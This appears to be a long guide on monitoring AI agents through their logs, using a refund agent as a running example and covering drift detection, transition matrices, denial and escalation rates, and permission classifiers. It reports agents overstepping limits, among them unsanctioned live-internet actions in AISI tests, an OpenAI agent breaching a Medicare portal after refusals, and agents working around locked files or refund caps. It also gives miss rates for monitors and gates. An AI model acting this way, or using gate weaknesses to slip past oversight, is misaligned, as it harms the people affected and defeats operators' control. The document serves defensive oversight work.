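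These are deliberate worst cases, because a language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's options. When Dabas and colleagues removed this overlap by swapping in memories from other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The overlap therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

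Many real tools have parameters of this kind. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as susceptible. The researchers tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and could induce drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one of their examples, a code repository that contains regulated health data goes from private to public.

Checks on single values will miss most of this, because "quick" and "public" are legitimate options that other users choose every day. Drift appears as a change in how often each option is chosen for a particular task. The shop should compare each customer with others who ask for the same kind of task, because a preference that had distorted every earlier session would look normal against the customer's own history. The log also needs to record which memories were in the agent's context, or nobody will be able to trace the change to its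 source.

### From a changed call to a changed outcome

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between action drift and outcome drift. Action drift is a change in the tool, its arguments or the structure of the steps. An argument counts as changed if it refers to a different entity, filter, scope or destination, but not if only the formatting differs. Outcome drift is a change in whether an attack succeeds, whether the agent violates a policy or whether it completes the task. The paper notes that action drift alone does not show a meaningful effect on security or on the task.

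Pan and colleagues find out which stored memory caused a problem by rerunning the agent from the same point with one memory rewritten to remove any suspicious instruction. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. They attribute an outcome to a memory only if rewriting it stops an attack, prevents a violation or rescues a failed task. Each memory needs a separate rerun, which is too slow for live use, so they train a smaller model to predict the results. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a false-positive rate of 10%, the smaller model found 55% to 73% of the harmful memories on three benchmarks.

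Action drift was still useful for detection. On two of the benchmarks, leaving it out of training hurt the detector more than leaving out any of the three outcomes. A change in the refund agent's arguments can likewise serve as an early sign, but its seriousness should be judged only once the outcome is known.

The same tool call can also have different effects. An email to one address may reach one customer, or 40,000 people if the address is a mailing list. A refund call may pay the customer once, twice or not at all. If the payment tool times out and the agent tries again, the payment provider may process both requests. The agent's log would then contain one error and one refund of $45, although $90 had left the shop's account.

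The shop should therefore measure effects from records that the agent doesn't write, and match them to sessions:

- The payment provider's records show how much money left, and which account received it.
- The order database shows what the customer originally paid.
- The warehouse's records show whether the goods came back.
- Bank disputes and complaints show some of the mistakes that nobody at the shop noticed.

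Some effects appear late. A bank may reverse a payment two months after the refund, so there has been more time for reversals of the trial's refunds than of last week's. If the shop counts every reversal to date, the trial will look worse than it should compared with last week. The shop should count only reversals that occurred within, say, 30 days of each refund, and wait until last week's refunds are 30 days old before comparing.

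### Week nine in money

The table compares week nine's refunds with those expected from 2,000 sessions at the trial's rates. It assumes that in both periods the median refund was $35 and 1% of refunds were above $180.

| | Expected from trial | Week nine |
|---|---|---|
| Median refund | $35 | $35 |
| Mean refund | $45 | $45 |
| Refunds above $180 | 13 | 20 |
| Number of refunds | 1,300 | 2,000 |
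| Money paid | $58,500 | $90,000 |

A monitor that checks each refund amount against the trial's quantiles would find the usual 1% above $180. The extra $31,500 comes entirely from the rise in refunds per session.

To judge the total, the shop needs to know how much it varies by chance. Suppose the standard deviation of a single refund is $36. If refunds occur independently, the standard deviation of the weekly total is

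√(1,300 × (45² + 36²)) ≈ $2,100

The 45² term is included because the number of refunds varies as well as their size. Week nine's total is 15 standard deviations above the expected total. Refunds in the same session are not independent, but even if this tripled the standard deviation, week nine's total would still be five standard deviations above the expected total.

Large refunds need a different method because they are too rare to change the total much. The shop can count how many exceed a high quantile from the trial. At the trial's rate per session, 20 or more refunds above $180 would occur by chance in about 4% of weeks, so a count of 20 alone gives little reason for concern. A threshold of 26 would raise a false alarm in about one week in a thousand. A higher quantile would focus on more expensive mistakes, but the shop could estimate it less precisely, because only 13 of the trial's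 refunds fall in the top 0.1%.

A record refund is weaker evidence of a change in the agent than it seems. If the agent has not changed, each of the 14,300 refunds (13,000 from the trial and 1,300 from a new week) is equally likely to be the largest, so the new week has a 9% chance of setting a record.

Neither a quantile nor the $500 cap limits the total of many small refunds. Twelve refunds of $45 to the same account come to $540, more than the agent may pay in a single refund. The shop should keep running totals for each order, customer and receiving account. The total refunded on an order should never exceed what the customer paid. For accounts, the shop can set the limit at a high quantile of the 30-day totals in the trial. The 30-day window should move forward daily, because a limit that resets on the first of the month allows somebody to collect the full limit twice within a few days.

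Running totals would also help to explain week nine, together with the outside records.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Customers return more items at once | More goods arriving at the warehouse, with no order refunded above its price |
| The agent pays some refunds twice | Orders with refunds above the price paid |
| Fraud | Many refunds to a few accounts, or refunds for goods that never came back |

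### Effects concentrated in a few runs

Harmful effects may also come from just a few sessions. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its tests are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary deployments, but the pattern is informative.

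According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models, and an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the actions had been distributed randomly, they would have affected about 18 runs. The average of 0.16 actions per run is a poor summary, since 112 runs had none and the other ten averaged nearly two.

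Sampling would also have been unreliable. A reviewer who read ten of the 122 logs at random would have had a 41% chance of missing every affected run. Incidents were far rarer in a review by Anthropic. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. If each incident involved one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including any of them.

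AISI noticed its incident through an effect, when its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July, three days after the runs began. The team contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI had not built its monitoring to watch the test as it ran. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and could now resume most of its evaluations.

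## The order of actions

The order of calls can matter even when two sessions contain the same calls with the same arguments and effects. An agent that pays a refund and then reads the policy makes the same calls as one that reads the policy first, but it can't use what it reads to decide whether to pay.

Security researchers have used the order of actions to detect intruders since the 1990s. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file) that ordinary programs made. They stored the sequences of a few consecutive calls in each record as a profile of the program's normal behaviour. If a later run contained many sequences missing from the profile, an intruder might have taken over the program.

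The same method works on tool calls, but a list of known sequences would miss the change in the refund agent because it does not record how often each sequence occurs. Pairs such as "order lookup, refund" occurred in the trial and would be on the list, so the 700 refunds in week nine that did not directly follow a policy read could all go unflagged.

### From a log to a transition matrix

A transition matrix records how often each action follows each other action. The shop can build one from its trial log:

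1. Choose the states. The simplest choice is one state for each tool, plus "start" and "end".
2. Go through every session and count how often each state follows each other state.
3. Add 1 to every count, so that no transition has a probability of zero.
4. Divide each count by the total of its row.

The counts below are invented, but they add up to the trial's totals.

| Previous state | Lookup | Policy read | Refund | Email | Human | End | Total |
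|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19,400 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Lookup | 24,500 | 20,050 | 450 | 1,400 | 600 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Policy read | 4,700 | 50 | 12,350 | 2,500 | 400 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Refund | 400 | 200 | 100 | 11,000 | 0 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Email | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| Human | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |

In the trial, no refund came directly after an email. Without step 3, any session with that pair would have a probability of zero, however normal the rest of it was. In step 3, the shop adds 1 to the count for each of the six possible next states, so the probability of a refund directly after an email becomes (0 + 1)/(15,000 + 6), or 1 in 15,006.

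Using more states describes behaviour more precisely but leaves fewer examples from which to estimate each transition's probability. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on estimating agents' reliability from their logs, groups actions into states automatically by features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the action is a retry. In the paper's illustrative data, a typical transition probability had a 95% interval about 0.11 wide, and the least certain had one 0.34 wide.

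To score a session, the shop takes the average log-probability of its *n* transitions:

score = (1/n) × Σ ln P(next state | current state)

The score is always negative, and typical sessions score closer to zero.

| Session | Total | Average of six transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup, lookup, policy read, refund, email | −2.43 | −0.40 |
| Lookup, lookup, refund, policy read, email | −11.82 | −1.97 |

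Both sessions contain the same five calls, so tool shares cannot distinguish them. Under the trial matrix, the second session is about 12,000 times less probable than the first.

### Why long sessions look improbable

Every transition has a probability below 1, so each one lowers a session's total log-probability. Thirty ordinary transitions at −0.40 each add up to −12, which is slightly lower than the total for the session in which the agent paid before reading the policy. An operator who ranked sessions by their totals would therefore mostly review the longest ones.

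Averaging removes this bias, but it can hide a single strange action. A refund directly after an email scores −9.6. In an otherwise ordinary session, it lowers the average from −0.40 to −1.94 if there are six transitions, but only to −0.56 if there are sixty. The operator can also record each session's least probable transition, though a long session has more chances to include a rare one. It is therefore best to compare both scores with those of trial sessions of similar length on the same type of task. The refund agent always makes five calls, so its scores need no adjustment for length, but a coding agent's would.

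Session length alone can predict failure better than some detectors that search for patterns in the session. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested detectors on 660 customer-service sessions from *τ-bench*, of which only 64 succeeded. Counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.716. A detector for repeated cycles scored 0.670, and one for rare patterns in a graph of the session scored 0.619. The best single signal was the distance between the model's internal activations and those from successful sessions. It scored 0.787, but only 0.679 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the part that length could explain.

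Failing sessions were longer than successful ones on the airline tasks but slightly shorter on the shop tasks. An operator should therefore measure how well length predicts failure on its own tasks before adopting a more complex detector.

Most failures in the study were also hard to detect from the order of actions, because the agent gave up and handed the task back. Only 66 of the 596 failed sessions contained an action that could be identified by replay as having made the goal unreachable.

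### The row that changed in week nine

The distances and tests used for tool shares also work on each row of a transition matrix. Comparing row by row shows which transition has changed, provided the shop corrects for the number of rows it tests.

The safety case assumes that a policy read comes before each refund. To check this, the shop has to read down the refund column, or build a second matrix in which each row lists what came before an action. The row for policy reads shows only what came after them. A refund came next after 59% of policy reads in the trial (12,350 of 21,000) and after 93% in week nine (1,300 of 1,400). This rise could be mistaken for a sign that the agent had become more careful, but it doesn't show what share of refunds had a policy read before them.

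The refund row of that second matrix contains the fall from 95% to 65%. If the shop groups all other preceding actions together, the row's total variation is 0.30, against 0.09 for the tool shares, and its chi-squared value is about 3,800, against 645. The row also matches one assumption in the shop's table, that the agent reads the policy before it pays, so the shop already has an owner and an agreed response for that assumption.

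Tool shares would not have identified this assumption. The trial had more policy reads than refunds, so the shares could have been the same whether a read came before every refund or before none. In week nine there were 1,400 reads and 2,000 refunds, so at most 70% of refunds could have come directly after a read. That is enough to show a breach of the 90% threshold, but only someone who already suspected a problem with policy reads would think to calculate it.

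The shop should next check which action came just before each of the other 700 refunds. If it was usually another refund, the agent may have read the policy once and then refunded several items, in which case the assumption might still hold. If it was usually an order lookup, the agent may have skipped the policy, or it may have read the policy and then rechecked the order. To find out, the shop has to look back more than one action.

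### How many previous actions to remember

A first-order model predicts the next action from the current one alone, so it gives the second refund the same probability in "policy read, refund, refund" as in "lookup, refund, refund". A second-order model uses the last two actions and can distinguish these cases, but it requires estimating more probabilities, 155 instead of 30 for the refund agent.

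*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to decide whether the extra memory is worth having. The criterion rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each probability it has to estimate:

AIC₂ − AIC₁ = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

Here *k* is the number of probabilities and *ℓ* is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole log. A positive result favours the first-order model. For the refund agent, the result favours the second-order model if that model raises the log-probability by more than 125.

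On the paper's synthetic data, this test rejected the first-order model for all 15 sets of sessions generated with two-step memory. A separate test, which compared how long the sessions took to succeed, rejected it for none of them. Together, the two tests accepted the first-order model for all 30 sets generated with one-step memory. These results show that the method can give the right answer on synthetic data, but not that the logs of real agents fit a first-order model.

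With a large log, AIC will favour a model with more memory even when the benefit is tiny. The trial has 120,000 transitions, so an improvement of 125 is only about 0.001 per transition. The shop should also check whether the second-order model flags different sessions.

The paper also notes that pooling transitions assumes the probabilities stay the same throughout a session. The refund agent breaks this assumption because its sessions always end after the fifth call, whatever that call was. The shop could deal with this by leaving the end state out of its scores.

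A simpler way to add memory is to build it into the states. The shop could use one state for refunds where the agent had read the policy at any earlier point in the session, and another for refunds where it hadn't. A first-order model would then be enough to tell whether the agent had read the policy before a refund.

### SafetyDrift

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) also uses states that carry memory. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules map the 60 possible states to five risk levels. For example, an agent that reads sensitive data and then irreversibly sends something over the network reaches the level "violated".

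The study ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks over 357 sessions and used 285 of those sessions to estimate the transitions.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

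Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent would eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from the design of the matrix, which has no state for a finished task, so "violated" is the only state in which a session can end. In the data, only 6 of the 157 sessions on system administration and debugging ended in a violation. The paper acknowledges that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

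In the matrix, an agent is also more likely to go straight to the violated state from the mild level than from the critical one, which makes the mild level look more dangerous. The paper attributes this partly to the task mix, because mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, and all 100 of those tasks ended in a violation.

The proposed monitor calculates the chance of a violation within the next few steps, using a separate matrix for each category of task. On 72 test sessions it detected 36 of 38 violations (95%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions (12%). A language model that judged each step separately detected 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe sessions.

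These results do not show that the order of actions helped. In the full data, all the communication sessions and 80 of the 100 data-handling sessions ended in a violation. The paper's sampling method implies that the test set had the same proportions. If so, a rule that flagged every session in these two categories before the agent took its first step would also have caught 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions.

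The labels are also crude, because they depend on which tools the agent used and what data it had read, not on what it sent. An agent that read customer records and emailed a properly anonymised summary would count as having leaked data.

The study's test of memory fits this explanation. Remembering two states instead of one improved predictions of the next state from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the monitor's detection and false-positive rates did not change.

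### Detectors that read the whole session

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compared ordered and unordered descriptions of an agent's plan. The unordered version turned each step into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. Three standard detectors using these averages had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A neural network that read the steps in order and compared them with the task scored 0.92.

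The comparison is weaker evidence about order than it appears. GPT-5 created the faulty plans by inserting one to three bad steps into good plans, so averaging failed partly because the good steps diluted the bad ones. The insertions also made the plans longer, which might have made some of them easier to detect. A different model, which ignored order but learned to match plans to tasks, scored about 0.82, so much of the improvement probably came from information about the task. The full detector's F1 still fell with length, from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more.

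*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the permitted order of actions from logs of normal sessions. The method arranges tools in levels and splits each session into short paths from one level to the next. A language model then summarises when each path is appropriate, for example that a referral to orthopaedics is appropriate for knee pain. The detector flags a new session if it contains an unknown path, or a known path in the wrong circumstances.

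They tested the method on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests, each with 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 was 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. Without the levels, the clinic agent's score fell to 0.756. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the method detected 132 of 140 sessions in which testers had tampered with the sequence. In one attack, a hidden instruction made an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities write its report before running the code to check it.

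Liu and colleagues treat tools on the same level as interchangeable, which avoids false alarms when order doesn't matter. But the method learns which tools are interchangeable partly from seeing them used in both orders. In the refund trial, 200 policy reads came directly after a refund, so the method might treat reading the policy and paying the refund as interchangeable and miss the change the shop cares about. The owner should specify any order the safety case relies on rather than leave the detector to learn it.

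*TrajAD* also tries to identify the step where a session went wrong, so that the agent can retry from that point. Its dataset contains 63,484 sessions, half of them with an artificial error such as a loop, a detour or a failure to stop. The trained model reached an F1 of 81.8%, and in 53.8% of cases it named the right step and gave a recognisable description of the error. Untrained models did this in less than 10% of cases. On a type of task not included in its training, the model detected errors about as well but located only 38.3% of them.

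Requiring a description matters because models can guess the position of an error. Early experiments for *TrajAD* without this requirement gave location scores of about 71.5%. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the session, was right 67% to 96% of the time in groups of sessions where the agent had mostly given up. This works because the labels put the error at the point where the agent gave up.

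The F1 scores for these three detectors come from tests in which about half the sessions were faulty. Where failures are rare, a much larger share of alerts would be false.

### Harmless causes of new sequences

A change to a tool can alter the order of an agent's actions without making the agent less careful. Suppose the shop updates its order lookup to also return the item's refund policy. The agent no longer needs to read the policy separately, so the share of refunds that directly follow a policy read could fall to zero even though the agent receives the policy every time. The shop could identify the update from the version field in the log, and would need a new indicator for the same assumption.

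Parallel calls can also produce false differences. Some agents send several calls at once, and if the log sorts them by when they finished, their order depends on which server answered first. The shop should record when the agent sent each call and which calls it sent together, then treat each group as a single action and ignore the order within it.

A new sequence may also reflect a better plan. If an updated model looks up each order once instead of twice, the lookup row will change a lot, but none of the shop's six assumptions requires a second lookup. But an agent that keeps trying an action after a safeguard has blocked it deserves attention, even if it eventually completes the task.

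The agent's surroundings can also change without any update to its software. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models three groups of equivalent scheduling tools. Only one group worked at a time, and which one worked changed without notice during 90 turns of conversation, while the tools' names and descriptions stayed the same. Ye split each conversation into several versions from the same point, and changed the group that worked in only some of them.

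| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, change to a group that had never worked before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 often called tools from several groups in the same turn. It kept to one combination of groups in only 9% of the periods after a possible change, compared with 50% to 66% for the other models. A sequence detector might therefore flag GPT-5.5 most often, even though GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks after the change.

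Wording also affected the sequences. In a test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when Ye presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when Ye presented them as competing providers. Telling the models to switch groups after a failure changed their behaviour only in some cases. After a change to a new group, the share of turns in which GPT-5.5 called no working tool fell from 18% to zero, while for MiMo-V2.5 it rose from 34% to 44%.

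An unchanged sequence can also be a sign of failure. After the change to a new group, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called no working tool in 57% of turns. If an agent repeats the calls that worked last week, its transition matrix may stay close to the approved one while its tasks fail. To notice this, the operator would have to record whether each call succeeded and whether the agent completed the task.

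## Denials and escalations

A denial is a call that a safeguard blocks, and an escalation is a decision that the agent hands to a person instead of making a call. Both are easy to count, but the counts depend on the safeguard and the people who answer the agent's requests, as well as on the agent.

### Choosing the denominator

A gate is a rule or classifier that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The shop can calculate seven rates from the logs of its gates and its staff queue.

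| Rate | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Denials per proposed action | Blocked actions | All actions the agent proposed, including blocked ones |
| Denials per session | Sessions with at least one denial | All sessions |
| Denials per tool | Blocked calls to one tool | All proposed calls to that tool |
| Escalations per session | Sessions in which the agent asked a human | All sessions |
| Escalations per doubtful case | Doubtful cases the agent escalated | All doubtful cases in a sample judged by staff |
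| Human approvals | Requests that staff approved | All requests that staff decided |
| Reversals | Decisions that a later review overturned | All decisions reviewed |

The share of sessions containing a denial rises as sessions get longer, even if neither the agent nor the classifier that blocks its actions has changed. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial from auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Vorwerck takes the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. In a session with 26 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false denial is 1 − 0.996^26, or about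 10%, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. With 200 harmless actions, the chance is 55%.

The shop should count reversed denials separately from reversed approvals, because many reversed denials mean the gate is too strict, while many reversed approvals mean somebody is too lenient. It should also review a random sample of decisions, because customers will contest a refused refund but rarely report one they should not have received.

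### Why a rise or a fall can be good or bad

An approved agent can have a steady rate of denials. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents and treats denials as part of normal operation, because the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. The shop can test for a change in this rate as it would for any other rate, but the direction of the change does not show whether it is good or bad.

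| Change | Denials | Escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, good news | A new rule blocks wrong refunds that used to go through | The agent asks about cases where it used to guess |
| Rise, bad news | The agent attempts more forbidden refunds | The agent can no longer handle routine cases |
| Fall, good news | The agent stops proposing forbidden refunds | A safer set-up makes many requests unnecessary |
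| Fall, bad news | The agent uses a route that the gate does not check | The agent guesses where it used to ask |

Claude Code can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Those requests became unnecessary because the sandbox limited the possible damage, provided it was configured correctly.

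Users can also switch off permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files.

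A denial rate can also stay the same while the risk rises. Suppose the refund agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are forbidden, and the gate blocks 80% of the forbidden ones and 0.2% of the rest. The shop would see 40 correct denials and about 20 false ones. If the agent then attempted 100 forbidden actions and the gate blocked only 40% of them, the shop would still see about 60 denials, but 60 forbidden actions would get through instead of 10. The shop can detect the drop in the gate's block rate by regularly testing it with forbidden actions.

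### Escalations in week nine

The refund agent made 100 escalations in week nine, the number expected for 2,000 sessions from the trial's rate per session. However, its rate of escalations per refund differed from the trial's.

| | Trial | Week nine |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Per tool call | 1% | 1% |
| Per session | 5% | 5% |
| Per refund | 7.7% | 5.0% |

At the trial's rate per refund, 2,000 refunds would have come with about 154 escalations, 54 more than occurred. Whether this is a real shortfall depends on why the agent is paying more refunds. The rate per session is the better guide if customers now return several items at once, since one escalation may cover three refunds. But if the agent now pays refunds it used to escalate, the rate per refund is better.

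The safety case relies on the agent escalating at least 80% of doubtful cases, not on either rate. To check this, staff have to find the doubtful cases, including those the agent did not escalate. Suppose they read a random sample of 200 sessions from week nine and judge 16 to be doubtful, and the agent escalated nine of them (56%). If the true share were 80%, a result this low would occur in only about 2.7% of such samples. The assumption has probably failed, though 16 cases are too few to estimate by how much. The shop would then require approval for the kinds of case the agent missed, as it agreed in advance.

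Staff should judge the sessions without knowing whether the agent escalated them. Otherwise, they may call a session doubtful because the agent escalated it, which would make the agent look better than it is.

### What the agent does next

An agent can respond to a denial in four ways. Suppose the payment tool rejects a $900 refund for a returned sofa.

- The agent stops and tells the customer that it cannot pay.
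- It asks a human to decide.
- It takes a permitted route and sends the customer to the web form, where staff process the refund.
- It tries again another way and pays two refunds of $450.

The last response is the most informative. The agent may not have known about the $500 cap before the denial, so its first attempt could be an innocent mistake. If it tries to achieve the same effect afterwards, the denial did not change its goal. If that attempt succeeds, the shop also learns that its gate can be bypassed. The number of denials would not show any of this, because the log contains one denial and two refunds within the cap.

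The shop can measure this with a workaround rate, the share of denials after which the agent tries to get the same result another way. The running totals the shop keeps for each order and receiving account would reveal a split refund. The rate should exclude repeated calls after a timeout, because a timeout is a technical fault, not a denial.

Workarounds can be very common when a refusal looks like a technical fault. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had three models continue them with a simulated user and tools. The next task required a change to a file that turned out to be locked. Each model got around the lock in 87 to 94 of its 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing or unlocking locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped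 getting around the lock completely, while the judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 sessions. The tools were simulated and a single model acted as both user and judge, so the figures do not show how often this happens in real use. But they suggest that a workaround is much stronger evidence about an agent when somebody has clearly forbidden the action.

The wording of a refusal can also affect what the agent does next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which catalogues design decisions for the software around an agent's model, warns that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends that the message say who or what refused the action and that the action did not take place. If the rule is firm, the message should also forbid workarounds. The shop should log the text of each refusal, because new wording could change the workaround rate without any change to the model.

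The line between a permitted route and a workaround is not always clear. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 first tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put the change in a different file that it was allowed to edit. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Recording the reason for each rule helps settle such cases. If the $500 cap exists to limit what the agent can pay without a human decision, splitting a refund defeats that purpose. But if the payment tool rejected a refund because the order number was missing, the shop wants the agent to try again with the number.

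### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics.

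The OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, according to documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then found an unauthorised way into the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

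Accounts differ on how clearly the agent was refused. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that blocks were telling it "no" and that it found a way around them. OpenAI said only that the model had difficulty obtaining the information before it took unauthorised actions. In both accounts, the agent met an obstacle and looked for another way in. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that trying again by another route after a refusal should have raised an alarm.

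Any refusals in this case came from the agencies' computers. An operator that counted only denials by its own gates would have missed them, so operators should also record refusals by outside systems. The failed attempt and the successful one involved different agencies, so a monitor that examined each website separately could have missed the connection between them.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of past training and test runs. On 10 September, the company told the Australian agency by email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. It had revised this by the end of the month, and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) lists credentials among the things OpenAI said the model had accessed.

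### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on denials and human approvals. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit files in the current project without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not its explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

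When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. After three consecutive denials or 20 in total, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present.

The two limits detect different things. If false denials were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that any given three harmless actions in a row would all be denied would be about one in 16 million. In practice false denials cluster, because an agent whose harmless action fails often tries something similar. Even so, three in a row is a reason to look at the session. Whether a session reaches the limit of 20 depends more on its length, since a harmless session would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists how many refusals should trigger a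 stop as an open question.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026. A company would see far fewer human approvals after the switch, even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

One reason for the switch was that users seemed to approve requests without reading them. They rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Anthropic concludes that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users can also reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing.

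A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so adding them as a second check would have reduced the classifier's misses only from 116 to 110.

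Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of the testers were working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

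The company's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and one Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain serious harm more often because the work is riskier, even if manual review works better.

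### One gate, several error rates

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7%, for artificial attempts to leak data, to 81%. Anthropic reported 17% for real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

The highest miss rate comes from an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). It used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

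| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier checked (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81.0% |

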